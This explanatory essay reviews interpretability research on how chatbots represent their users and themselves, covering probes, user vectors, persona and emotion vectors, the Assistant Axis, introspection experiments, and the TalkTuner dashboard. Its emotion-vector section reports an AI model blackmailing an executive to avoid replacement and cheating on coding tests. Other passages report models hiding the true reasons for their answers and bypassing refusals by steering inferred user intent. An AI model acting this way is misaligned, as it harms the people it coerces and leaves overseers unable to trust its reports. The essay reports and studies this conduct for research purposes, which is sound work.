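A dashboard should show the age the chatbot has assumed, which may differ from the age a user gives in a survey. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore measured the assumption that a chatbot's answer reflects, which they call a revealed belief. At the end of a conversation they added a question whose answer depends on the attribute being measured, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the chatbot recommended an office in Tokyo, it had assumed that the user lived in Japan. A second language model judged which assumption each answer reflected.

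Transluce used LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, to read these assumptions from the activations. LatentQA replaces the probe with a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the chatbot's activations in ordinary words. The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question, such as what gender the chatbot assumes the user is. The researchers replace the decoder's activations at the question marks with ones recorded from the chatbot, and train the decoder until its answers agree with what the chatbot's replies revealed.

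To train the decoder, the researchers wrote prompts covering 80 user attributes. In each prompt, hidden instructions disclosed something about the user, such as that she exercises a few times a month. The user then asked a related question, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only the cases in which the chatbot's reply reflected the disclosure, which left about 79,000 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They recorded activations only from the user's question, so that the decoder couldn't just copy the disclosure. Unlike a probe, the decoder could also answer questions about attributes missing from its training.

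The most relevant test used PRISM, a set of real chatbot conversations with people who had also completed a survey. The decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when Choi and colleagues asked the chatbot to guess. In 73 per cent of cases, it matched the gender implied by the chatbot's later replies, more often than a probe trained on the survey answers did. Researchers often train probes on such facts about users, and a dashboard built that way could describe the user correctly but misreport the chatbot's model of them.

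None of these figures is high for an attribute with two common values. Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure, because the follow-up question can create the assumption it is meant to detect. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that avoided such a bias, one for an obituary and one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life, and these worked only for gender in the smaller model. For real conversations, the study therefore compares the decoder with the chatbot's own assumptions only on gender.

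Holmov and colleagues took a more direct route. For each conversation, they asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including education, political orientation and intent, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then trained a small system to carry this information from one copy of the chatbot to another:

1. The first copy processes the conversation. A matrix A compresses its activation h from 4,096 numbers to 128, giving a user vector v = Ah.
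2. The second copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B expands the user vector and adds it to the second copy's activation g, which becomes g + Bv.
3. Training adjusts A and B, and nothing else, until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

The second copy's only information about this particular user is in the 128 numbers. Probes could read the attributes from the user vector nearly as well as from the full activations, with scores within 4 percentage points. Different users' vectors pointed in almost the same direction. The average vector described a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, although only "benign" was a confident reading. A person who revealed little would start out close to this default.

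With both methods, someone has to decide what to ask. Holmov and colleagues allowed three values for income and three for gender, so their user vector can't show that a chatbot has put someone in a category nobody listed. The Transluce decoder accepts open questions, but someone still has to think of them. If a chatbot's most important assumption about a user is that she is a journalist or is lying about a deadline, neither method would reveal it unless someone thought to check for it.

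### Does changing the user model change the answers?

Holmov and colleagues also steered chatbots with the user vector. To make a chatbot treat a man as a woman, for instance, they computed the average user vector for each gender, took the difference and added it through B. They measured how often steering changed the chatbot's multiple-choice answer about the user. In Llama, 78 per cent of answers flipped, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary steering of equal strength and 13 per cent for a random push. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models, at 13 and 23 percentage points.

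Much of the gain came from where the vector entered the network. With the same user vector, the learned B did better than a random matrix in 85 of 86 interventions on Llama and in 62 and 71 of 86 on the other two models. Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder that read a single middle layer was about as accurate as one that read every layer, but only the second could reliably change the chatbot's behaviour. Along with the two sets of probes from 2024, this suggests that a dashboard will often need separate mechanisms for its readings and its controls.

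The sliders would also interfere with one another. In Llama, steering flipped the intended attribute 78 per cent of the time, but it flipped each of the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. Flipping a multiple-choice answer is a weak test of steering, since the researchers trained A and B on the same kind of question. Their example of a film recommendation that changed with the user vector is closer to what a user would notice, but it is only an illustration.

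The team also tested whether Llama's model of the user affects its refusals. Four of the 13 attributes concerned trust and hostility, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial, and the directions for these four were nearly the same. A classifier that used only the position along the intent direction predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether Llama would refuse a prompt. The team then gave Llama a standard set of harmful requests and shifted the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign. Refusals fell from 98 to 62 per cent, though the requests were the same. Changing the user's inferred gender had no more effect than a shift in a random direction.

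Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model's perception of the user is part of its safety mechanism. But their examples of adversarial users came largely from adversarial prompts, so the "intent" direction may partly represent how harmful the request is. Pushing against it would then make the request seem less harmful, rather than making the user seem better intentioned. The gender control doesn't rule this out. A better test would compare the same request from users with different apparent motives, such as a locksmith and a burglar who both ask how to open a particular lock.

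Whichever explanation is right, the result creates a problem for dashboards that let users adjust the chatbot's model of them. A user who gets an unexplained refusal might want to know that the chatbot has classed her as hostile. But if she could change that classification with a slider, so could someone with harmful intentions.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether demographic cues change the films a chatbot recommends. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with a demographic cue in each of the user's messages and the other with neutral remarks instead. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs for each, on five open models. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, but cues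 associated with White users changed them in none.

They also measured how far apart the activations were within each pair. A larger internal difference usually went with a larger change in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87, and the link weakened when the recommendations barely changed. To test whether the internal difference caused the change, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences to get a direction w of length 1 for each demographic dimension, and intervened with

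h′ = h − α(h·w)w

At α = 1, this removes the activation's component along w. In Qwen3-8B, when a conversation contained cues about both race and age, weakening the race direction reduced the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by 12.8 percentage points, while weakening a random direction had almost no effect. Weakening the relevant direction generally worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased their influence.

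However, the strongest results used α = 5. Since 1 − 5 = −4, this reverses the race component and makes it four times as large, rather than removing it. These results show that the direction can affect the recommendations, but not how much the original signal contributed. The intervention was also rarely precise. The targeted kind of content fell significantly in seven of 18 tests with two kinds of cue, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven.

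### A belief about the user, or a stereotype in the text?

Suppose a user asks for advice on clothing design, and a probe classifies the user as female. The network might represent the user as a woman, or it might represent clothing design as a feminine subject without estimating who is asking. Either would raise the probe's reading and could lead to recommendations aimed at women. If the user then asks about car repairs, an estimate of the user's gender should persist, while an association with the topic should fade.

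The 2024 probes can't separate these possibilities, because the subject matter of the training conversations was correlated with the users' attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on introductions instead, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe itself has learned a list of feminine hobbies. When clothing design still raises the probe's reading, the association must already be present in the chatbot. But a direction learned from "I am a woman" may represent femininity in general as well as the user's gender.

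The conversations in which stereotypes contradict the introduction are a more useful test. If a chatbot has a firm estimate of the user's gender, the estimate should not change when a man asks about clothes. Llama's high retention over six neutral rounds seems to reflect such an estimate, since the introduction was by then far back in the text. But stereotypes could still override it, which suggests that the estimate is weak or that the probe reads a mixture of the estimate and the topic.

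Bouchaud and Ramaciotti address another part of the problem by including rich neighbours and poor women in their prompts, so a probe that responded to any mention of wealth would have failed in training. Their tests on names and occupations, however, used only hints about the user. In the two-copy method, the second copy never sees the conversation, so it can't be reacting to the words in it. But the vector's 128 numbers have room for more than 13 attributes, so the vector might carry the topic, and the second copy might then be guessing the gender from that again.

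Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their matched conversations don't separate demographic content from the topics that go with it. A child's mention of playground games could lead a chatbot to suggest children's films simply because the topic is playgrounds. They cite a 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which the topic of real conversations could account for most of the change in a model's answers.

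A more precise experiment would keep the wording nearly the same and change only the person it describes. In one conversation the user would say "I love clothing design," and in the other, "My brother loves clothing design." If the reading for the user's gender moved equally in both, it would reflect the topic, whereas a change only in the first would mean the network was attributing something to the user. The researcher could then switch to another topic and check whether the reading persists and whether steering it changes the next answer.

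The man who asks about clothing design gets the wrong recommendations whichever account is right, so he may not care about the difference. It matters more for the label on the dial. If the chatbot has only detected a feminine topic, a dashboard that reports "female" could offend him over a judgement the chatbot never made. Correcting the dial may also do little, since the topic is still in the conversation.

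### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 24 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. They are much weaker than the commercial chatbots that most people use. Outside researchers can't obtain the activations of those chatbots, but they can vary who the user appears to be and compare the answers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed a user's favourite sports in the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5, as if the chatbot had remembered them from an earlier conversation, and asked it to choose between pairs of careers. It recommended the stereotypically male career 83 per cent of the time when the sports were associated with men and 63 per cent when they were associated with women. When users asked directly for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98 per cent of the time and asked for more context. A user who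 tested the chatbot for bias by stating their gender would therefore have missed the difference.

In a larger 2026 study, *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people, including 70 well-known people in AI and 70 ordinary Americans. They supplied this information through Claude Code, a programming assistant that normally includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. For instance, Claude had to estimate whether it would carry out its own decision in a dilemma or solve a difficult exam question.

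The average differences were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its own decisions with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and it rated its chances on exam questions 1.5 points lower. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its decisions and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, one of the critics who called language models "stochastic parrots", Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

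Claude's behaviour was typical. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. When she was the apparent user, 22 of the models expressed less confidence in their own decisions, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment on Claude, its written reasoning explicitly mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, though some older models had done so in as many as 64 per cent of cases. Reading a chatbot's reasoning would therefore be a poor substitute for reading its user model.

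These studies establish that answers depend on who the user appears to be, even in large commercial models. They don't show that a readable user model causes this, because the researchers saw only text. An email address could affect the answer through an estimate of the user's expertise, an inference that the conversation may be a test, or a tendency to write cautiously around certain names.

Anthropic can inspect its own models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe Claude's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description kept more of the information in the activations. Researchers don't have to choose in advance which attributes to look for, and the descriptions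 sometimes mentioned the user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues about them.

The researchers used the method to study a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the Russian reply. The team then found a likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language.

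This is a rare look at what may be a user model inside a commercial chatbot, and it helped the developers find a fault. But the descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on their general themes and on claims that recur from one token to the next. References to the eventual language of the reply recurred in all five conversations they analysed. But they counted any mention of that language, so the result can't distinguish "the user is a Russian speaker" from "the reply will be in Russian". The faulty training data could have taught the model either. The method can also turn an edited description back into activations, so researchers could test this by changing only the claims about the user and checking whether the model then replied in English.

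## Laboratory evidence that chatbots model themselves

Researchers have no outside person to compare a reading of the system model with, so they test it against what the chatbot does next. Since 2025 they have found directions in activation space that track flattery, desperation and how far a chatbot has strayed from its usual character, and some of these directions also change its behaviour. There is much less evidence that any of them is a network's representation of itself.

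### How researchers make a trait vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that first probed user models, introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are trait vectors that software can compute from a description of the trait in ordinary words. The team demonstrated them on traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used the same approach on a small Llama model. For empathy, they proceeded as follows:

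1. Claude wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. Claude also wrote 40 situations that could bring out either manner, such as a close friend losing a job.
3. The Llama model responded to every situation under all ten prompts, which gave 400 replies, and the researchers recorded its activations.
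4. A model from OpenAI rated the empathy of each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a reply only if its rating was on the intended side of 50.
5. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
6. They subtracted the average for the detached replies from the average for the compassionate ones. The difference is the trait vector.

Suppose a network has only three numbers per token, and the compassionate replies average (3, 1, 2) while the detached ones average (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the trait vector, (2, −1, 0). The third number cancels out because it is the same for both. Anything else the two sets of replies share, such as the subject of job loss, should cancel out too.

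Projecting new activations onto the vector gives a score for the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait, such as one that further training introduced by accident.

In their 2026 study, Karny and colleagues tested such scores for six traits. For each trait, Claude wrote 100 system prompts requesting it at levels from 1 to 10. The scores closely matched the requested levels, with a straight line accounting for at least 90 per cent of the variation for every trait. However, the researchers did not compare the scores with how the chatbot then behaved. The network was processing the prompt as part of its text, so the score may partly reflect the instruction itself. A harder test would be to score a chatbot that becomes sycophantic without being instructed to.

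Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits by how strongly each model showed them without steering and how much steering increased them. In Qwen, 24 traits were already strong and hardly increased with steering, 28 were weaker but increased, and one was neither strong nor increased by steering. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models. The largest increases were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

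This gives designers a reason to prefer dials that can vary, such as sycophancy, to dials that would probably stay near the top whatever happened, such as resourcefulness. But the standard method can fail for a trait that users would want to know about. The OpenAI model refused to write examples of "evil" replies, so there were no examples to average.

### The Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to continue text by and about all kinds of characters. Further training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a chatbot strays from that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies per role, and averaged the activations for each role into a vector.

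In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The normal assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the normal assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations in each of four areas. The chatbots stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The drift therefore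 seems to be mostly a response to what the user has just written. The reading on a gauge based on the axis might well return to the assistant end as soon as the user asked for help with a task such as a spreadsheet.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the reading predicts harm by creating 2,750 opening exchanges in which a chatbot played a role, and following each with 440 harmful questions. Chatbots that began further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The reading therefore accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation (the correlations squared). An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Readings near the assistant end very rarely came before a harmful answer, so in this experiment the reading was a better sign of safety than of danger.

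The team also used the axis to limit drift, by a method they call activation capping. It replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If the reading h·v is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ near the normal assistant's average reading and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

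Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that try to make a chatbot misbehave by giving it a harmful character, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter would still work after a 60 per cent reduction. The reduction may be smaller on new prompts because the researchers chose the capping settings after trying many others.

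The axis also changes with the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it separately in 31 languages for the same Qwen model. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 between two independent English versions, 0.91 between Spanish and English, and only 0.38 between Swahili and English.

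When Yoo and colleagues applied the English cap to the other 30 languages, the model's normal state fell below it in every one. A dashboard calibrated in English would therefore warn a Swahili speaker that the chatbot was out of character even when it was behaving normally. The choice of axis had a smaller practical effect on steering, as pushing the model away from the assistant end produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis than with the English one.

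### Emotions, fiction and intent

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They stress that these vectors do not imply that Claude feels anything.

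The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous raised the reading for "terrified". On eight test messages, readings at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A dashboard meant to show the tone of the coming reply should therefore use the reading at the last token before it.

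Some of the effects on behaviour were large. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with no honest solution, strengthening "desperate" from its lowest to its highest setting raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent.

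In one example of such cheating, the model's writing showed no sign of desperation. This is some of the best evidence for reading the system model from activations, since even a careful reader of the transcript would have missed the state that was affecting the model's behavior.

It is harder to say whose emotion a gauge would show, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the user, Claude and characters in a story. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The team also trained a probe to detect emotions that a speaker has but isn't expressing. It did much better than chance on the kinds of dialogue used in training, but on ordinary documents the passages it rated highest had little emotional content. The probe did not find a lasting mood in Claude, if it has one. A dial marked "mood" would therefore be misleading, and a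 description of the coming reply's tone would be closer to what the vectors measure.

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg hoped for readings that included fiction, deception and intent, but the evidence for these three is thinner. The Assistant Axis comes close to a fiction gauge because it separates role-play from the normal assistant. However, a chatbot can invent a court case in its ordinary helpful voice, and nothing about the axis suggests it would detect this.

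The tools most relevant to intent, such as the one Anthropic used to investigate Claude's unexpected Russian replies, turn activations into text. Huang and colleagues report that expert auditors have used such tools to find hidden motivations and to detect that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) offers a further clue. In strategic games, vectors for a model's own behaviour were partly separate from vectors for what it expected of others. The model's rhetoric could also diverge from its strategy, and a deception gauge would have to detect this.

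### Could a user simply ask?

Anyone can ask a chatbot about itself, even a commercial model whose activations outsiders can't see. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that the right questions might reveal useful information, but it is hard to know when to believe the answers.

Chatbots' explanations of their own answers are unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a particular answer and then asked for its reasons. The models generally gave plausible justifications that left out the bias. When researchers planted hints in the prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

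Models also sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A dashboard could read the probabilities directly instead of relying on the model's answers.

A model's correct answer about itself may not come from introspection. For example, a model can sometimes identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites later work showing that it does this using surface cues in the text, which anyone could use.

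A chatbot's description of its character may not match its conduct either. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four small open models towards and away from risk. They measured the models' answers to two personality questionnaires and their choices in two gambling-like games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon. They counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effect of steering in random directions.

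Vectors made from descriptions of risk-takers changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their choices in none. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed those choices in all 16 tests and had weak effects on the questionnaire answers. By combining the two kinds of vector, the team could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks.

This is a problem for dashboards as well as for asking the chatbot, because one of the description-based methods was the one used to compute persona vectors. A "risk-taking" dial built that way might track how the chatbot would describe itself rather than what it would do. The result may not apply to every trait. Sycophancy and empathy are largely matters of how a reply is written, so a vector computed from written replies is more likely to capture them. The emotion vectors, which were computed from stories,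 did affect choices such as blackmail. But a designer can't assume that a vector for a trait will predict decisions.

### Experiments on introspection

Some experiments find that models have limited access to their own internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that these models did this better than other models could. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that its outputs do not reveal, although the review cautions that accurate answers alone are often not enough to establish introspection.

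In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested several versions of Claude more directly. Lindsey told the model that "thoughts" might be injected into its activations, added a vector for a concept, and asked whether the model noticed anything. In one case the vector came from text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. The vector had not yet affected anything the model had written, so the model couldn't have worked this out by rereading its own words.

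The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, even with the injection at the most effective layer and strength. With no injection, the models Anthropic had released to the public did not report an injected concept in any of 100 trials. Lindsey warns that much of what the models add, such as how the thought "feels", may be made up. These models are more than a year old, and the most capable ones did best, so newer ones may do better.

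Later work supports the basic finding but not the idea that such reports are detailed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something had been added without identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things, such as an apple. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found no false alarms and traced most of the ability to the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that training can also produce part of this ability in a model with only 7 billion parameters, which learned to name injected concepts it had not been trained on.

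*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from this research that such access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. The injections are also artificial, and a chatbot that notices a sudden disturbance may not notice a gradual slide into flattery, which is what a user would want to hear about.

For now, a separate readout has an advantage over asking the chatbot because it doesn't depend on introspection. Users can also compare it with the chatbot's own account. If a chatbot denies flattering someone but a well-tested readout for flattery is high, the user has a reason to check the answer elsewhere. If introspection becomes reliable, asking the chatbot could replace some of the readouts.

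### Does any of this amount to a model of itself?

Suppose researchers find a direction that is strongly present just before flattering replies. They might claim any of the following:

- **It predicts flattery.** High readings tend to come before flattering replies.
- **It causes flattery.** Adding the direction makes replies more flattering, and removing it makes them less so.
- **It represents the chatbot as flattering.** The network uses it to keep track of its own conduct.

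It takes separate evidence to show that a direction in a chatbot's activations predicts flattery, that it causes flattery, and that it represents something about the chatbot. The direction could predict flattery only because it detects a user who is seeking compliments. It could cause flattery by making pleasant words more likely, without representing anything about the chatbot. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) recommends treating such vectors, even when steering works, as a summary of a representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

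Researchers could test whether a direction represents the chatbot itself by asking the chatbot to summarise a novel in which a courtier flatters a king. A direction that represents flattery in general should be active during this task, but one that represents "I am flattering the user" should not. The emotion vectors seem to fail this kind of test. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but these were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The representations therefore track whoever is speaking rather than Claude in particular.

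The Assistant Axis is a more ambiguous case. When Lu and colleagues added it to two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the models' text described more therapists and consultants. The axis therefore seems to have begun as a representation of helpful people, and later training may have linked it to being an AI. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that representations with this kind of origin can still be important, because a chatbot acts by writing the part of a character.

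The strongest evidence for self-representation comes from another experiment by Lindsey, who inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked Claude about it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude therefore seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change to its activations and where it locates the change. In both studies a network uses information about itself, but the tasks are too narrow to show that it has a general model of its own behaviour.

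Most dashboards don't need the chatbot to have a model of itself, because a warning light only has to predict the chatbot's behavior and a slider only has to change it. But the light has to work in the user's language and in ordinary conversations. Its label also shouldn't claim more than a prediction, since "This reply is likely to flatter you" is easier to justify than "The chatbot knows it is flattering you".

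Deception, by contrast, can't be identified from the text alone, because a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle may be either mistaken or lying. A light that only predicted false statements would come on in both cases. To justify labelling the light "deception", researchers would have to show that the network represented the correct date and gave another to mislead the user.

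## A study of people who saw and edited the chatbot's model of them

In 2024 Chen and colleagues, whose laboratory had trained the first user-model probes, built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard beside it showing the probes' readings. They asked 19 people to use it for everyday advice. The readings were sometimes wrong, but most participants still wanted to see them.

### The dashboard

TalkTuner ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B and displayed four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each one, it showed categories such as "adolescent" or "upper class" with the probe's confidence as a percentage, which it updated after every turn. Users could also pin an attribute to a value, which steered the chatbot towards that value, and then regenerate the last answer to see what changed. In an example from Yida Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*,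 the chatbot suggested more masculine clothes after someone pinned the gender to male.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, tried the dashboard for an article in The Atlantic, excerpted in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* (2025). When he asked for a baby-shower gift, the gauges indicated that he was a young, middle-class woman, and the chatbot suggested nappies and wipes. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the class gauge moved to upper class and the chatbot suggested luxury brands. He then said that the baby was his boss's and that he would be setting out from a factory in Queens. The gauges changed to a working-class man, and the chatbot suggested a baby blanket or a thank-you card.

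The suggested gifts changed along with the gauges, but each new sentence could also have changed the suggestions directly, so pinning the gauges is a better test.

Accounts of the dashboard disagree about which attributes it displayed. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, an article for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, lists race among them. So does the center's 2026 notice of the article, also titled *Inside the Black Box*. Chen and colleagues' paper, revised in October 2024, has no race category, and Zittrain's list matches the paper's.

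Chen and colleagues originally included a non-binary gender category. They removed it because the invented conversations used for training had many problems, such as confusing non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A non-binary person using TalkTuner would see only "male" and "female", whatever the chatbot's activations contained.

### What the participants did

Each of the 19 participants used an ordinary chat window, a version with a dashboard that only displayed the readings, and a version whose dashboard also had the controls. Their tasks were to choose an outfit for a party, plan a trip and draw up an exercise plan. They also filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most participants had technical backgrounds.

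Chen and colleagues call TalkTuner a design probe, meaning a prototype that designers give to people early on to learn how they react and what problems the designers didn't foresee. The term is unrelated to the classifiers called probes. The three tasks suit this purpose because a person's age or income could reasonably affect the advice. But none of the tasks has a correct answer, so the study could not measure whether the dashboard helped anyone make a better decision.

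### How often the readings were right

After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were correct 78 per cent of the time on average. The same kind of probe had scored at least 94 per cent on invented conversations. Accuracy rose as each conversation went on and the participant revealed more. Weaver writes that the chatbot became more accurate as it engaged with more users, but the paper does not describe it learning from one participant to the next.

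It is hard to say how good 78 per cent is without a baseline. Most of the participants were students or researchers, so nearly all of them were probably adults with some college education. If all of them were, a dashboard that always displayed "adult" and "college" and tossed a coin for gender would score

(100 + 100 + 50)/3 ≈ 83 per cent

The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the readings responded to what people wrote, because fixed guesses would not have improved. TalkTuner's starting guesses had room to improve if they were as odd as those Neplenbroek and colleagues later found in two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. When users discussed neutral subjects and said nothing about themselves, the age probes for both models tended to settle on "child".

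Across all turns, the readings were correct 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Chen and colleagues warn that this gap is based on few women and may not be statistically significant. Only six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them. With so few people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

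Other evidence makes such a gap plausible. In a later study, the average user vector described a man. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 that indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time when users' interests clashed with their stated gender. If a woman asks TalkTuner only about a trip, her messages may provide little evidence to shift its estimate away from "male".

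### Wrong about the person, right about the chatbot

Chen and colleagues found that a dashboard reading could be wrong about the user but right about the chatbot's behaviour. A woman who sees "male" on the dashboard would naturally assume that the dashboard has made a mistake, but if the chatbot then gives her an exercise plan for a man, the reading helps her understand that answer.

Suppose ten women use a chatbot that treats four of them as men. A dashboard that accurately reports the chatbot's model of each user will show the correct gender for only six of them. If the designers try to improve on this 60 per cent by retraining the probe on the users' real gender, they may get the dashboard to show all ten as women. But the chatbot will still treat four of them as men, and the dashboard will no longer show this.

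So anyone who calls a dashboard accurate needs to say what it is accurate about. TalkTuner's 78 per cent measures agreement with the participants, not with the assumptions behind the replies. The gap between men and women is ambiguous for the same reason. The chatbot may have misjudged more of the women, which would be a fault in the chatbot, or the probes may have measured its assumptions about them incorrectly, which would be a fault in the dashboard.

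A user who sees a wrong reading can check whether it affects the answer by pinning the correct value and regenerating the answer. If nothing relevant changes, she has less reason to worry about the reading, though the steering may have been too weak to have an effect.

### Biases that participants found

One participant was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When the user model was set to a lower socioeconomic status, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days without being asked. A traveller with less money might want a cheaper holiday, but could save money in other ways. Like the missing direct flights to Hawaii in the laboratory tests, the shorter trip would have been hard to notice if the user had not specified a length.

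Some women found that the chatbot gave them fuller answers when it classified them as men. In an ordinary chat window, they would have seen only one of the two answers. Asking the chatbot what it assumed about them would probably not have helped either. Neplenbroek and colleagues had simulated users ask three newer models about the user's gender, race, age or class after a conversation full of stereotypes. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of their answers, even where the probes indicated that group far more often.

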